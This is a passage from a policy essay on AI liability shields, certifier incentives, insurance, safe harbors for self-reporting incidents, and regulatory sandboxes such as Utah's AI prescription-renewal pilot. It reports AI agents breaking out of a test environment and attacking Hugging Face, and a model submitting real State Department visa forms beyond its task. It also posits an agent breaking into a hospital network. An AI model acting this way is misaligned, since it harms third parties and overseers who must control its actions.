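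The SAFETY Act's protections came closest to a court ruling after a gunman fired on a Las Vegas music festival from a hotel in 2017. MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel, had hired a security contractor for the festival whose services were certified under the Act. In 2018 MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, asking federal judges to declare that the Act barred their claims. The secretary of homeland security had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, and the victims' lawyers argued that the Act therefore did not apply. MGM agreed in 2019 to pay up to $800 million to settle, before any court had decided whether the Act applied.

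The program is therefore good evidence that companies will accept a review in return for limited liability, but weak evidence that the exchange makes products safer. It also avoids two problems with Ball's plan. The government does the reviewing, so sellers can't shop for an easy certifier, and the required insurance leaves some money for victims. But the department reviews each product for a particular security purpose, which is a much narrower task than judging a general-purpose AI model.

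### Certifiers that compete by being lenient

If developers choose and pay their certifiers, a certifier can win business by requiring less of them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom" and noted that the worst penalty a certifier faced under the first version of SB 813 was losing its designation. Fathom had told the committee that only a handful of organizations were qualified to become certifiers, and that it was one of them.

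Ball's main remedy is revocation, which he calls "a blunt instrument." If one client of a lenient certifier causes a major harm, all the certifier's other clients may lose their protection too, so developers have a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lax.

The earlier worked example shows where revocation might fail. Suppose a strict certifier requires $10 million of care and a lenient one accepts $6 million. If the commission revokes the lenient certifier's license before the developer has spent anything, the developer faces its costs without a shield, which are $29 million if victims recover all their losses and $12 million if they recover only 30%. The developer will choose the strict certifier if the chance of revocation is above about 17% in the first case and 67% in the second. Revocation therefore has the least effect on developers with little to fear from lawsuits, the same developers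 that the shield could make safer.

Revocation would also remove protection from careful developers that used the same certifier. If one certifier covered most of the industry, the commission might hesitate to expose all of those companies to lawsuits at once. If revocation applied only to future harm, the victims of the accident that revealed the problem would still be unable to sue.

Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing their certifiers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this in Gujarat, India, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.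 Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show the effect of random assignment alone. Random assignment would also remove the competition for clients that Hadfield, Clark and Ball rely on to improve certifiers' methods.

California's law is milder. It lets developers choose and pay their certifiers, but payment cannot depend on the result. A certifier may still be lenient with a client it hopes to keep. Ball also suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff can come from the industry.

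A legislature could instead let victims sue a careless certifier. This would give the certifier its own reason to be strict, but a small auditing firm could not pay for a large accident. A firm with $20 million in assets could cover only 2% of the $1 billion harm in the worked example. Shavell's problem of companies that can't pay what they owe would then apply to the certifier instead of the developer. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers could judge how thoroughly the certifier inspects.

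### Insurance as an alternative

Insurers could also inspect developers directly, and they have a financial reason to be strict because they pay when something goes wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers base the price of covering an AI agent on test results and the system's safeguards. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.) The paper's precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

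A shield that depends only on passing an inspection is cruder than such pricing, because it gives a developer the same protection whether the developer barely passes or far exceeds the standard. In the worked example, if a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, an insurer that could tell extra care from standard care would charge it about $5 million less for taking extra care. Extra care costs only $4 million more, so the developer would choose it, whereas a full shield led it to cut back.

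Insurance does not help where liability is weak, however. If victims recover only 30% of the harm, the discount for extra care shrinks to $1.5 million, less than the cost of that care. A liability shield could still make the developer safer. Requiring the developer to buy more coverage might also work if liability is weak because it lacks assets, but not if victims rarely sue.

Supporters of certification can also point out that insurance is not always available. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment struggling to find affordable coverage. The same may be happening with AI. Trout and colleagues report that insurers are starting to exclude AI risks from their policies, and that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could produce claims from many customers at once.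 The paper's proposals for the largest disasters include government backstops and a mutual insurer owned by the developers. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, told Axios that certification wouldn't remove all risk but would create "less risk than the industry standard."

The two approaches can also work together. The insurance paper, whose many coauthors include Fathom employee Bri Treece, recommends that insurers use a customer's audit report, if one exists, when deciding whether to cover that customer. An insurer that relied on these reports would have good reason to reject those from lenient certifiers, because it would pay for losses from problems the certifiers missed.

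## Protection for auditing and reporting incidents

A company that looks for faults in its own product creates evidence against itself. Suppose a developer tests an AI agent before release and finds that it sometimes ignores an instruction to stay out of other companies' systems. An engineer describes the problem in an email, managers decide the risk is small, and the agent later breaks into a hospital's network. American plaintiffs can usually demand such documents after suing, and the email would help them prove the company foresaw the harm. A competitor that never ran the test would have no such email. It may still lose a similar lawsuit, since a court can decide that a reasonable company would have tested, but the plaintiff then has to show what the test would have found.

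Existing law reduces this problem a little. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent, but many courts don't extend the rule to the investigation that led to the repair. Companies can also ask lawyers to run the investigation, which often keeps the findings out of court but prevents other developers whose systems have the same fault from learning about it.

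Reporting a fault to a regulator is risky because the regulator can impose a fine. A safe harbor has to make reporting worthwhile but still leave penalties large enough to deter violations.

### What a reporter should pay

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how large the discount for reporting should be. In their model, someone who breaks a rule can report it and pay a set fine, or stay silent and risk a larger one. Violators report if the fine for reporting is slightly less than the larger fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

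Suppose the fine for failing to secure a test environment is $10 million, and the regulator catches one violator in five. A violator that doesn't report then faces an expected penalty of $2 million. The table compares three penalties for companies that report.

| Penalty for reporting | What a violator does | When breaking the rule pays |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Reports | Whenever it saves any money |
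| $1.9 million | Reports | When it saves more than $1.9 million |
| $5 million | Stays silent | When it saves more than $2 million |

Forgiving the whole fine gets companies to report but removes their reason to obey the rule. Halving the fine to $5 million produces no reports, because that is still more than the expected cost of staying silent. The $1.9 million penalty gets companies to report and leaves deterrence almost unchanged. For example, a company that would save $1.5 million by neglecting security still obeys the rule.

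Kaplow and Shavell found two advantages in lower penalties for companies that report their own violations. The regulator doesn't have to investigate those companies, so it can maintain the same threat against the rest at lower cost. Violators also pay a predictable, moderate sum instead of risking a very large one, which matters if they dislike risk. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, added a third advantage, which is that a company that reports can start limiting the damage at once, while one that stays silent may do so only if it is caught.

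In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators already know what they have done, but an AI developer often doesn't, and finding out costs money. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its test environment is insecure, and a thorough check would cost $100,000. If it doesn't check, its expected fine is $500,000. If it checks and reports any violation for a penalty of $1.9 million, its expected cost is $575,000, so it is better off not checking. Checking costs less only if the penalty for reporting is below $1.6 million. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) treats looking for violations and avoiding them as separate incentive problems, and proposes that fines depend on how hard a company looked.

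Private lawsuits are harder to deal with. Suppose a report about the insecure environment alerts a victim with a $50 million claim and raises the chance of a successful suit from 10% to 50%. The developer's expected damages rise by $20 million. Waiving the fine saves the developer only $2 million, so a regulator that controls only the fine can't persuade it to report. A legislature could bar plaintiffs from using the report in court, but some of them would never have learned the cause of their injury without it. Keeping the report from them altogether would protect the developer at their expense.

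### The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy

Since the mid-1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an audit policy that lowers fines for companies that discover and report their own violations of environmental law. To qualify, a company must have found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program. It must report the violation to the EPA within 21 days and normally correct it within 60. It must also prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency.

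The policy gives a company no credit for finding a violation through monitoring that the law already requires, or for reporting one that an inspector or a plaintiff was about to find. It also excludes repeat violations and violations that caused serious actual harm.

An EPA fine has two parts. One reflects the seriousness of the violation, and the other takes back what the company gained by breaking the law. Under the agency's audit policy, a company that meets every condition pays none of the first part, and a company that meets all of them except systematic discovery pays a quarter of it. The agency generally still collects the second part, though it can waive a small sum. It also generally doesn't recommend criminal charges against a company that qualifies. The policy binds only the agency, so other people can still sue.

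Suppose a factory saved $300,000 by delaying a pollution filter, and the seriousness of the violation would add $700,000 to its fine, for a total of $1 million. If it reports the violation and qualifies fully under the policy, it pays only $300,000. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, it will stay silent if the chance of detection is 20%, because the expected fine is then $200,000. If the chance is 40%, the expected fine is $400,000 and it will report. On this account, the policy should attract companies that expect to be inspected.

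*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) combined records of disclosures under the policy with the agency's enforcement records. It found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently faced one of several kinds of enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) found a similar result in hazardous waste data. Facilities that were frequently inspected disclosed more than those that were rarely inspected.

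Stafford also found that disclosing a violation lowered a facility's chance of future inspection, and that facilities with poor compliance records gained more from this than those with good records. Stafford concluded that companies might disclose strategically, reporting one violation to keep inspectors from finding others. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) gives some support to that suspicion. The violations that companies reported were typically less serious than those the agency found, and many concerned paperwork. But a company with a good audit program might also catch problems while they are small, so the pattern doesn't prove that companies were hiding worse ones.

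In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that reported violations. Those companies then improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, which suggests that most had earned the lighter treatment. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), the same researchers studied which companies kept their promise to police themselves, using data on industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Companies under heavy regulatory surveillance were more likely to keep the promise. Those that had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions were less likely to, as were those with a history of poor compliance.

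Stafford found that poor compliers gained most from reduced inspections, and Short and Toffel found that they were least likely to improve. Together, these findings raise doubts about the policy, but they come from different environmental programs and may not describe the same companies. None of the studies could randomly assign companies to disclose. A company that reports a violation may already have hired a better safety manager, in which case it would have improved without the policy.

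For AI, the more important finding is probably that companies disclose violations more often after inspections. The EPA and state agencies inspect factories, but AI developers face much less routine inspection. Their expected penalty for staying silent is therefore lower, so a reduced penalty gives them less reason to disclose.

### Proposals for AI companies and their auditors

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers regularly give safety information to governments, independent experts and one another. It called for reports on "near misses" and dangerous capabilities as well as actual harm. The main existing collection, the AI Incident Database, held more than 2,000 reports at the time but covered only harm that deployed systems had already caused.

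The paper identifies legal liability as one of four obstacles for developers, along with trade secrets, damage to reputation and the fear that competitors won't take part. It also points out that requiring companies to disclose their test results may deter some from testing rigorously, like the developer in the example above that preferred not to pay for a check.

Some of the remedies don't involve liability. Developers would give details of a model's design only to governments, but would share information about risks and safeguards more widely. Competitors would receive reports without the reporting company's name, but governments would know who sent them. Only developers that contributed information would receive any. Companies could also pay a bond at the start and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith.

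Kolt and colleagues suggest that a compulsory reporting system include safe harbors against liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework," modeled on those in environmental and financial regulation. They would pair these with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. They don't specify how far the protection should extend, and the two fields offer different models. US banking law protects a bank if a customer sues it for reporting a suspicious transaction. The EPA's policy goes further by reducing the fine for the reported violation itself.

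If the developer whose agent broke into a hospital reported the incident, the banking model would protect it from lawsuits over the report itself, such as one for revealing confidential information, but not from the hospital's claim. An EPA-style rule would reduce the regulator's fine but also leave the hospital's claim intact. That claim would be the developer's largest expense, and only a rule that blocked it or stopped the hospital from using the report as evidence would address it.

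Brundage and colleagues' 2026 proposal for auditing the most advanced AI developers would protect the auditors but not the companies they examine. An auditing firm earns modest fees and has few assets compared with a developer, yet the developer might sue the firm over an honest report that lowered the developer's share price. Without protection, auditors might refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an outside opinion is most valuable.

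The protection would apply to good-faith testing under rules of engagement disclosed beforehand. Its conditions on disclosure and sensitive data would be much like those Longpre and colleagues proposed for outside researchers. The paper rules out blanket immunity and warns against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the scope of the audit. This could happen if the auditor had immunity and the developer could use the audit as a defense.

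The paper takes no firm position on legal shields for developers that agree to audits. It argues that the case for a shield is strongest where users knowingly misuse a system in ways that best practices could not have prevented, and that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

The audited company still faces the risk that an audit will produce evidence against it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary or redacted version of their report and give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A plaintiff would presumably ask for the full version. A developer with something to hide might therefore restrict what its auditors see, and Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors will have difficulty confirming that they have received everything. They suggest, among other measures, paying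 rewards to employees who reveal what a company left out. This would raise the expected penalty for not reporting, which is the other way to encourage reporting in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

### The White House asks for reports

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Under conditions like the EPA's, many of these disclosures would have come too late to qualify for a reduced penalty.

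Laws that require incident reports have left gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to state officials, the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

At the end of September, President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its first case came from Anthropic, which had reported itself. The company had been testing a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department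 processed none of them.

Anthropic disclosed an incident to the State Department on October 8. The next day, Axios published a statement in which the task force said that AI companies have a national security obligation to disclose and remedy such incidents. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. It was therefore not a true mandate, despite the article's headline.

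The task force's leaders nonetheless took a threatening tone, warning that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Because the warning was prompted by a company that came forward, other developers may have concluded that disclosing incidents invites threats.

At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to build a system for developers to report breaches and other problems. It did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force also adopted its charter, which began a "short 120-day window" to advise on how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That window closes in mid-February 2027. On October 16, NIST and two federal security agencies published voluntary practices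 for handling incidents during the training of advanced models.

### Who was to be protected

The task force discussed legal protection at a meeting on November 12. The two main news reports on the meeting describe the protection differently.

| | Reuters, November 13 | Eastland, November 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A statement from an administration spokesperson | An unnamed administration official |
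| Who would report | Operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies | AI companies |
| Protection | Unspecified relief from the fear of "legal consequences" | Limits on regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer |
| Stage | Discussion of options | A recommendation to agencies |

The 12-month figure comes from *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). According to Eastland's source, task force officials told agencies that their standards for taking action after cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. Eastland presents this as a reversal from October, when the administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland's earlier article, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026), covers that policy.

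Both accounts may be accurate. Agencies' policies on cyber incidents generally apply to the company that was attacked, whether it is a bank or an AI developer, so one change could help both. Reuters also reported that Michael spoke about national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, but it connected the promise of legal relief only to infrastructure operators. The claim that AI companies would get the relief therefore rests on one anonymous official and is less well documented than the claim that operators would.

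In either version, the relief would be limited because "regulatory liability" means only fines and other action by agencies. An agency can decide not to impose its own fines, but it can't stop a state attorney general or an injured person from suing. As with the waived fine in the earlier example, the offer would do little for a developer that fears a large private claim.

Neither report names an agency that accepted the recommendation, so it is unclear whether any did. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) stressed that Reuters had described a discussion, not "an adopted rule or new legal protection." On November 30, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

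A 12-month limit would suit old incidents better than new ones. A company that had kept quiet about a breakout could report it during the year and clear its record. A company that discovered a problem in the eleventh month might still be investigating when the protection ended. If the government later renewed the offer, companies might learn to delay reporting until the next one. Reporting is the only condition mentioned in the published accounts, with no systematic audit or deadline for fixing the fault, so companies would have to do much less than the EPA requires.

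Outside auditing moved faster. On December 3, the White House published commitments from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Each company also promised to have an internal team monitoring safety by then, and minimum internal standards for technical controls by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the commitments covers what happens if an auditor finds a violation. The companies will therefore create the kind of evidence described at the start of this section, with no new protection for themselves or the auditors.

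### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

A federal law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. Before it passed, companies worried that monitoring their networks for attackers might violate wiretapping law, and that sharing information with competitors might violate antitrust law. The Act allows private companies to monitor their own systems for security purposes, and to share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another and with the government. An indicator might be the address an attack came from or a description of the weakness it exploited.

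A company that follows the Act's procedures gets several protections:

- Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the monitoring or the sharing itself.
- Sharing for security purposes generally doesn't violate antitrust law.
- Sharing with the government doesn't waive legal privileges or trade secret protection, and the public can't obtain the information through a freedom of information request.
- Agencies generally can't use what they receive to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them.

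The main condition is that the company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat before sharing. If it shares electronically with the federal government, it generally has to use a system run by the Department of Homeland Security to keep its protection from lawsuits. The Act doesn't require companies to share information or maintain any particular level of security.

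The Act would only partly protect the reporting of AI incidents. Nobody could sue Hugging Face for passing on details of the attack to other companies, and OpenAI could share the same technical details with similar protection. But the Act protects only the sharing, so it wouldn't block a claim against OpenAI for the break-in. The rule against using the shared information for enforcement wouldn't clearly help either, because it covers only lawful activities. Many of the incidents that AI researchers most want to hear about also contain no threat indicator. For example, the Act probably wouldn't cover a report that a model had misled its testers without attacking any computer system.

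Congress has never made the Act permanent. It lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. According to EconoTimes, Public Law 119-103, approved on September 2, 2026, moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. That was still the scheduled date in early December. A September 8 note by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) still gave the earlier date.

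If the Act expires, it will still protect information that companies shared beforehand. A bank that detects an intrusion on December 12 could not count on that protection, so its lawyers would have to check the wiretapping, privacy and antitrust rules before it warned other banks. The task force was looking for ways to make such warnings more common.

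## Supervised permission to use data or test products

Reduced fines and protected reports don't help a company whose product is illegal to operate. State and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so a company that builds such a program needs permission before it can serve patients. A regulatory sandbox provides temporary, supervised permission.

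The company first applies to the regulator, describing the product, the rule that blocks it, and the likely benefits and risks. The two then agree on a plan that limits what the product may do, who may use it and for how long, and lists the safeguards. During the trial, the company reports its results, and the regulator can tighten the terms or end the trial. When the time is up, the company has to stop unless it gets an extension or ordinary approval, or the law changes.

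Permission can influence companies that a liability shield cannot. In the earlier example, a developer whose victims recovered only 20% of their losses ignored the shield and took no care. Suppose instead that the law bans its product, and a regulator offers to lift the ban if the developer takes standard care. If the product would earn $25 million, the developer accepts, since standard care and the remaining damages cost it only $14 million. Victims can still sue, so a developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes still has reason to take extra care. But the offer gives the developer a reason to take standard care only if the regulator would otherwise enforce the ban.

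### The EU's sandboxes

Before it was amended, the EU's 2024 AI Act required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2, 2026. A company applies to a national authority, which has three months to decide. The two then agree on a plan that sets out the trial's goals, methods, conditions and timetable. *Article 58* of the Act requires simple procedures for applying, taking part and leaving, and small companies generally pay nothing.

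During the trial, the authority advises the company on risks and on what the law requires. The company must address any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If it can't do this effectively, the authority can suspend the trial, even permanently, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024). At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence when it seeks ordinary approval. The bodies that check its system must take the report "positively into account."

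Authorities also may not fine a participating company for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and its terms and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, according to the clause reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*. But the company remains liable for any damage the trial does to other people. If a hospital tests a startup's software for sorting emergency patients and sends a seriously ill patient home based on its output, the patient can sue the startup even if the startup did everything the regulator advised.

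The protection from AI Act fines has limited value because the Act mostly does not apply to systems still in development. A company that tests its software on old records in its own office usually would not face a fine under the Act anyway. It risks fines if it tests in real-world conditions or if another law applies. If a data protection authority helps supervise the trial and gives guidance on compliance, the company is also protected from fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. This protection may be more valuable, since GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

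### Personal data for public projects and bias tests

The GDPR generally prohibits an organization from collecting personal data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. Article 59 of the AI Act relaxes that rule inside a sandbox, where a participant may reuse lawfully collected data to develop a system that serves a substantial public interest in areas such as health, the environment, energy, transport or public services.

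For example, a company might want to train a system to find early cancers, using scans that hospitals took to treat their patients. It can use the scans only if it needs them to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and anonymous or synthetic data wouldn't work. It has to keep them in an isolated environment that only authorized staff can access, watch for risks to the patients' rights, and stop the work if necessary. The work can't lead to decisions that affect those patients. The company must also keep logs and delete the scans when it leaves the sandbox or when their retention period ends. The authority publishes a short summary of the project.

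Article 10(5) deals with a narrower problem and applies outside sandboxes too. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias, but the GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data, including data on ethnicity, religion and health. A supplier of hiring software can't easily tell whether its product rejects too many disabled applicants without knowing which applicants are disabled. Article 10(5) lets the supplier use that information if it is "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias and other data would not be enough. The supplier must protect the data with up-to-date security and techniques such as replacing names with codes, restrict and record access, and keep the data from other organizations. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete the data when it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

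No regulator has to approve this beforehand. The supplier decides whether the use is strictly necessary, and a data protection authority can disagree later. That makes Article 10(5) quicker to use than Article 59, but a cautious company may still avoid the test because the authority might not accept its reasons.

### Platform data for researchers

Outside researchers can also get permission to use data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms. It lets vetted researchers study the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must be about systemic risks, such as effects on elections or minors, or about the platforms' efforts to reduce those risks. The rule covers an AI developer only if it runs a platform or search engine of that size.

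Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, request only the data they need, and promise to publish their results free of charge. Their application must explain how they will keep the data secure and confidential and protect people's privacy. The regulator can end their access if they stop meeting the conditions.

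If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to give researchers the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative.

Researchers could not use this route until October 29, 2025, so any record of successful requests covers little more than a year. A count of approvals would also overstate success, because an approved researcher may still have to wait while the platform objects. A separate rule in Article 40 covers data that is public on a platform and requires no vetting by a national regulator. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to this public data.

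| Permission | Who can use it | Purpose | Regulator's prior approval | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 59 | Sandbox participants | Developing AI for specified public interests | Yes, through the sandbox | When the company leaves the sandbox or the retention period ends |
| AI Act, Article 10(5) | Providers of high-risk AI | Finding and correcting bias | No | When the provider has corrected the bias or the retention period ends |
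| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers | Studying systemic risks on large platforms | Yes | When the approved access period ends or the researcher stops qualifying |

### Utah's agreements

Utah uses contracts to set state rules aside for individual companies. Its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to negotiate these contracts, called regulatory mitigation agreements. Under the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), an applicant must show that it has the expertise and money to run a trial responsibly, that the benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, and that the trial's size and length suit those risks. Each agreement must specify the safeguards, the limits on use, and what the company must tell consumers and report to the state.

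The Office must audit participants regularly. It can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and companies have no property right in continuing to participate. An agreement lasts up to 12 months. Since May 2026, the Office has been able to extend it twice, for 12 months each time, while the earlier law allowed only one extension. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also sign the agreement, and the Office can't change a rule for everyone.

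Doctronic, a company that offers medical advice through an AI chatbot, signed an agreement in October 2025 and launched its prescription service in Utah in January. The service renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, lists the rules that the state set aside. The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlawful practice without a license. It also relaxed some rules on remote medical care, including the duty to make a medical record and give patients access to it. The Division won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long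 as the physician doesn't deal directly with the patient. The Office's current guidance states that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which seems to conflict with that clause.

Patients keep their right to sue. The Office adds that companies in the program must carry malpractice insurance for AI-related risks or self-insure, and can't use their terms of service to disclaim liability broadly. Utah can waive only its own rules, and the pilot also depends on the federal Food and Drug Administration. The Associated Press reported that the agency has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene.

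### How a renewal works

A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against an electronic prescription network, and its AI asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and whether the medicine is working. If the case looks routine, the AI recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. If it finds a complication or conflicting information, it passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

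The original plan had three stages of human review.

| Stage | Patients | Review by a physician |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward |
| Three | All later patients | A sample of 5–10% of renewals each month |

The Office later made the first stage longer. Each group of drugs now has to reach 250 filled prescriptions by itself, and the Office must approve the move to the second stage. It also removed two drugs from the list, a headache medicine containing butalbital and the heart drug flecainide.

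Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals its AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints. It also has to report any harm it learns of and supply random samples of cases with patients' details removed. If it breaks its obligations and can't produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement becomes void and the Division can enforce the ordinary rules again.

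### Results so far

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and either the first or a second physician considered 97% appropriate. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

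At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommendations to renew. The first physician would want more information in about 65 of them, and in about 22 neither physician would support the renewal. The other 280 requests would go to a physician, including about 87 that didn't need to. The Office welcomed this caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

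These figures are weak evidence of safety. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the Office has started an independent review. The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had not asked about. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that the Office later told the state medical board it had improved the records requirements.

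The original agreement also did not set a minimum rate at which physicians had to agree with the AI. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, which also renews prescriptions, requires physicians to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short of the first threshold, although the two companies may not measure agreement in the same way.

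Even perfect agreement would leave some doubt, because dangerous errors could be too rare to appear in the sample. If physicians found none in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,250 renewals without one, that upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, or 240 dangerous errors per 100,000 renewals. The American College of Physicians argued in a letter to the medical board that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe to use independently.

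About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Physicians were still approving every renewal, so this shows that the AI had worked with physician review but not that it was safe by itself. Outside experts who tested the system had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The Office had no robust evidence of benefits yet and planned to measure most of them in later stages.

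The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and the Office's guidance describes any continuation as a new decision. That month, the Office also signed agreements with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

Utah is also preparing a permanent law. On November 24, the Office posted draft language that would divide medical AI by how much a clinician reviews before the system acts. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the company behind a system would be held responsible as a health care provider, with no protection from malpractice claims. If the legislature adopts this language, companies could move from the sandbox to permanent rules.

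### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. It would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations that obstruct its AI product. The company would have to describe the foreseeable risks to health, safety and consumers' finances, and explain how it would reduce them.

The agency that enforces the regulation would have 90 days to respond, and not responding would count as having no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House office. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times. The company would have to report any harm within 72 hours.

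A single waiver could therefore last ten years, compared with a maximum of three in Utah. The bill also reverses what happens if the regulator does nothing. In Utah, no trial can begin until the agency signs, so a lack of staff delays companies. Under the SANDBOX Act, an agency with too few experts could miss the deadline and lose the chance to rule on a risky application. A waiver comes closer to repealing the regulation as it lasts longer and more companies receive one.

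### Effects on funding and on safety

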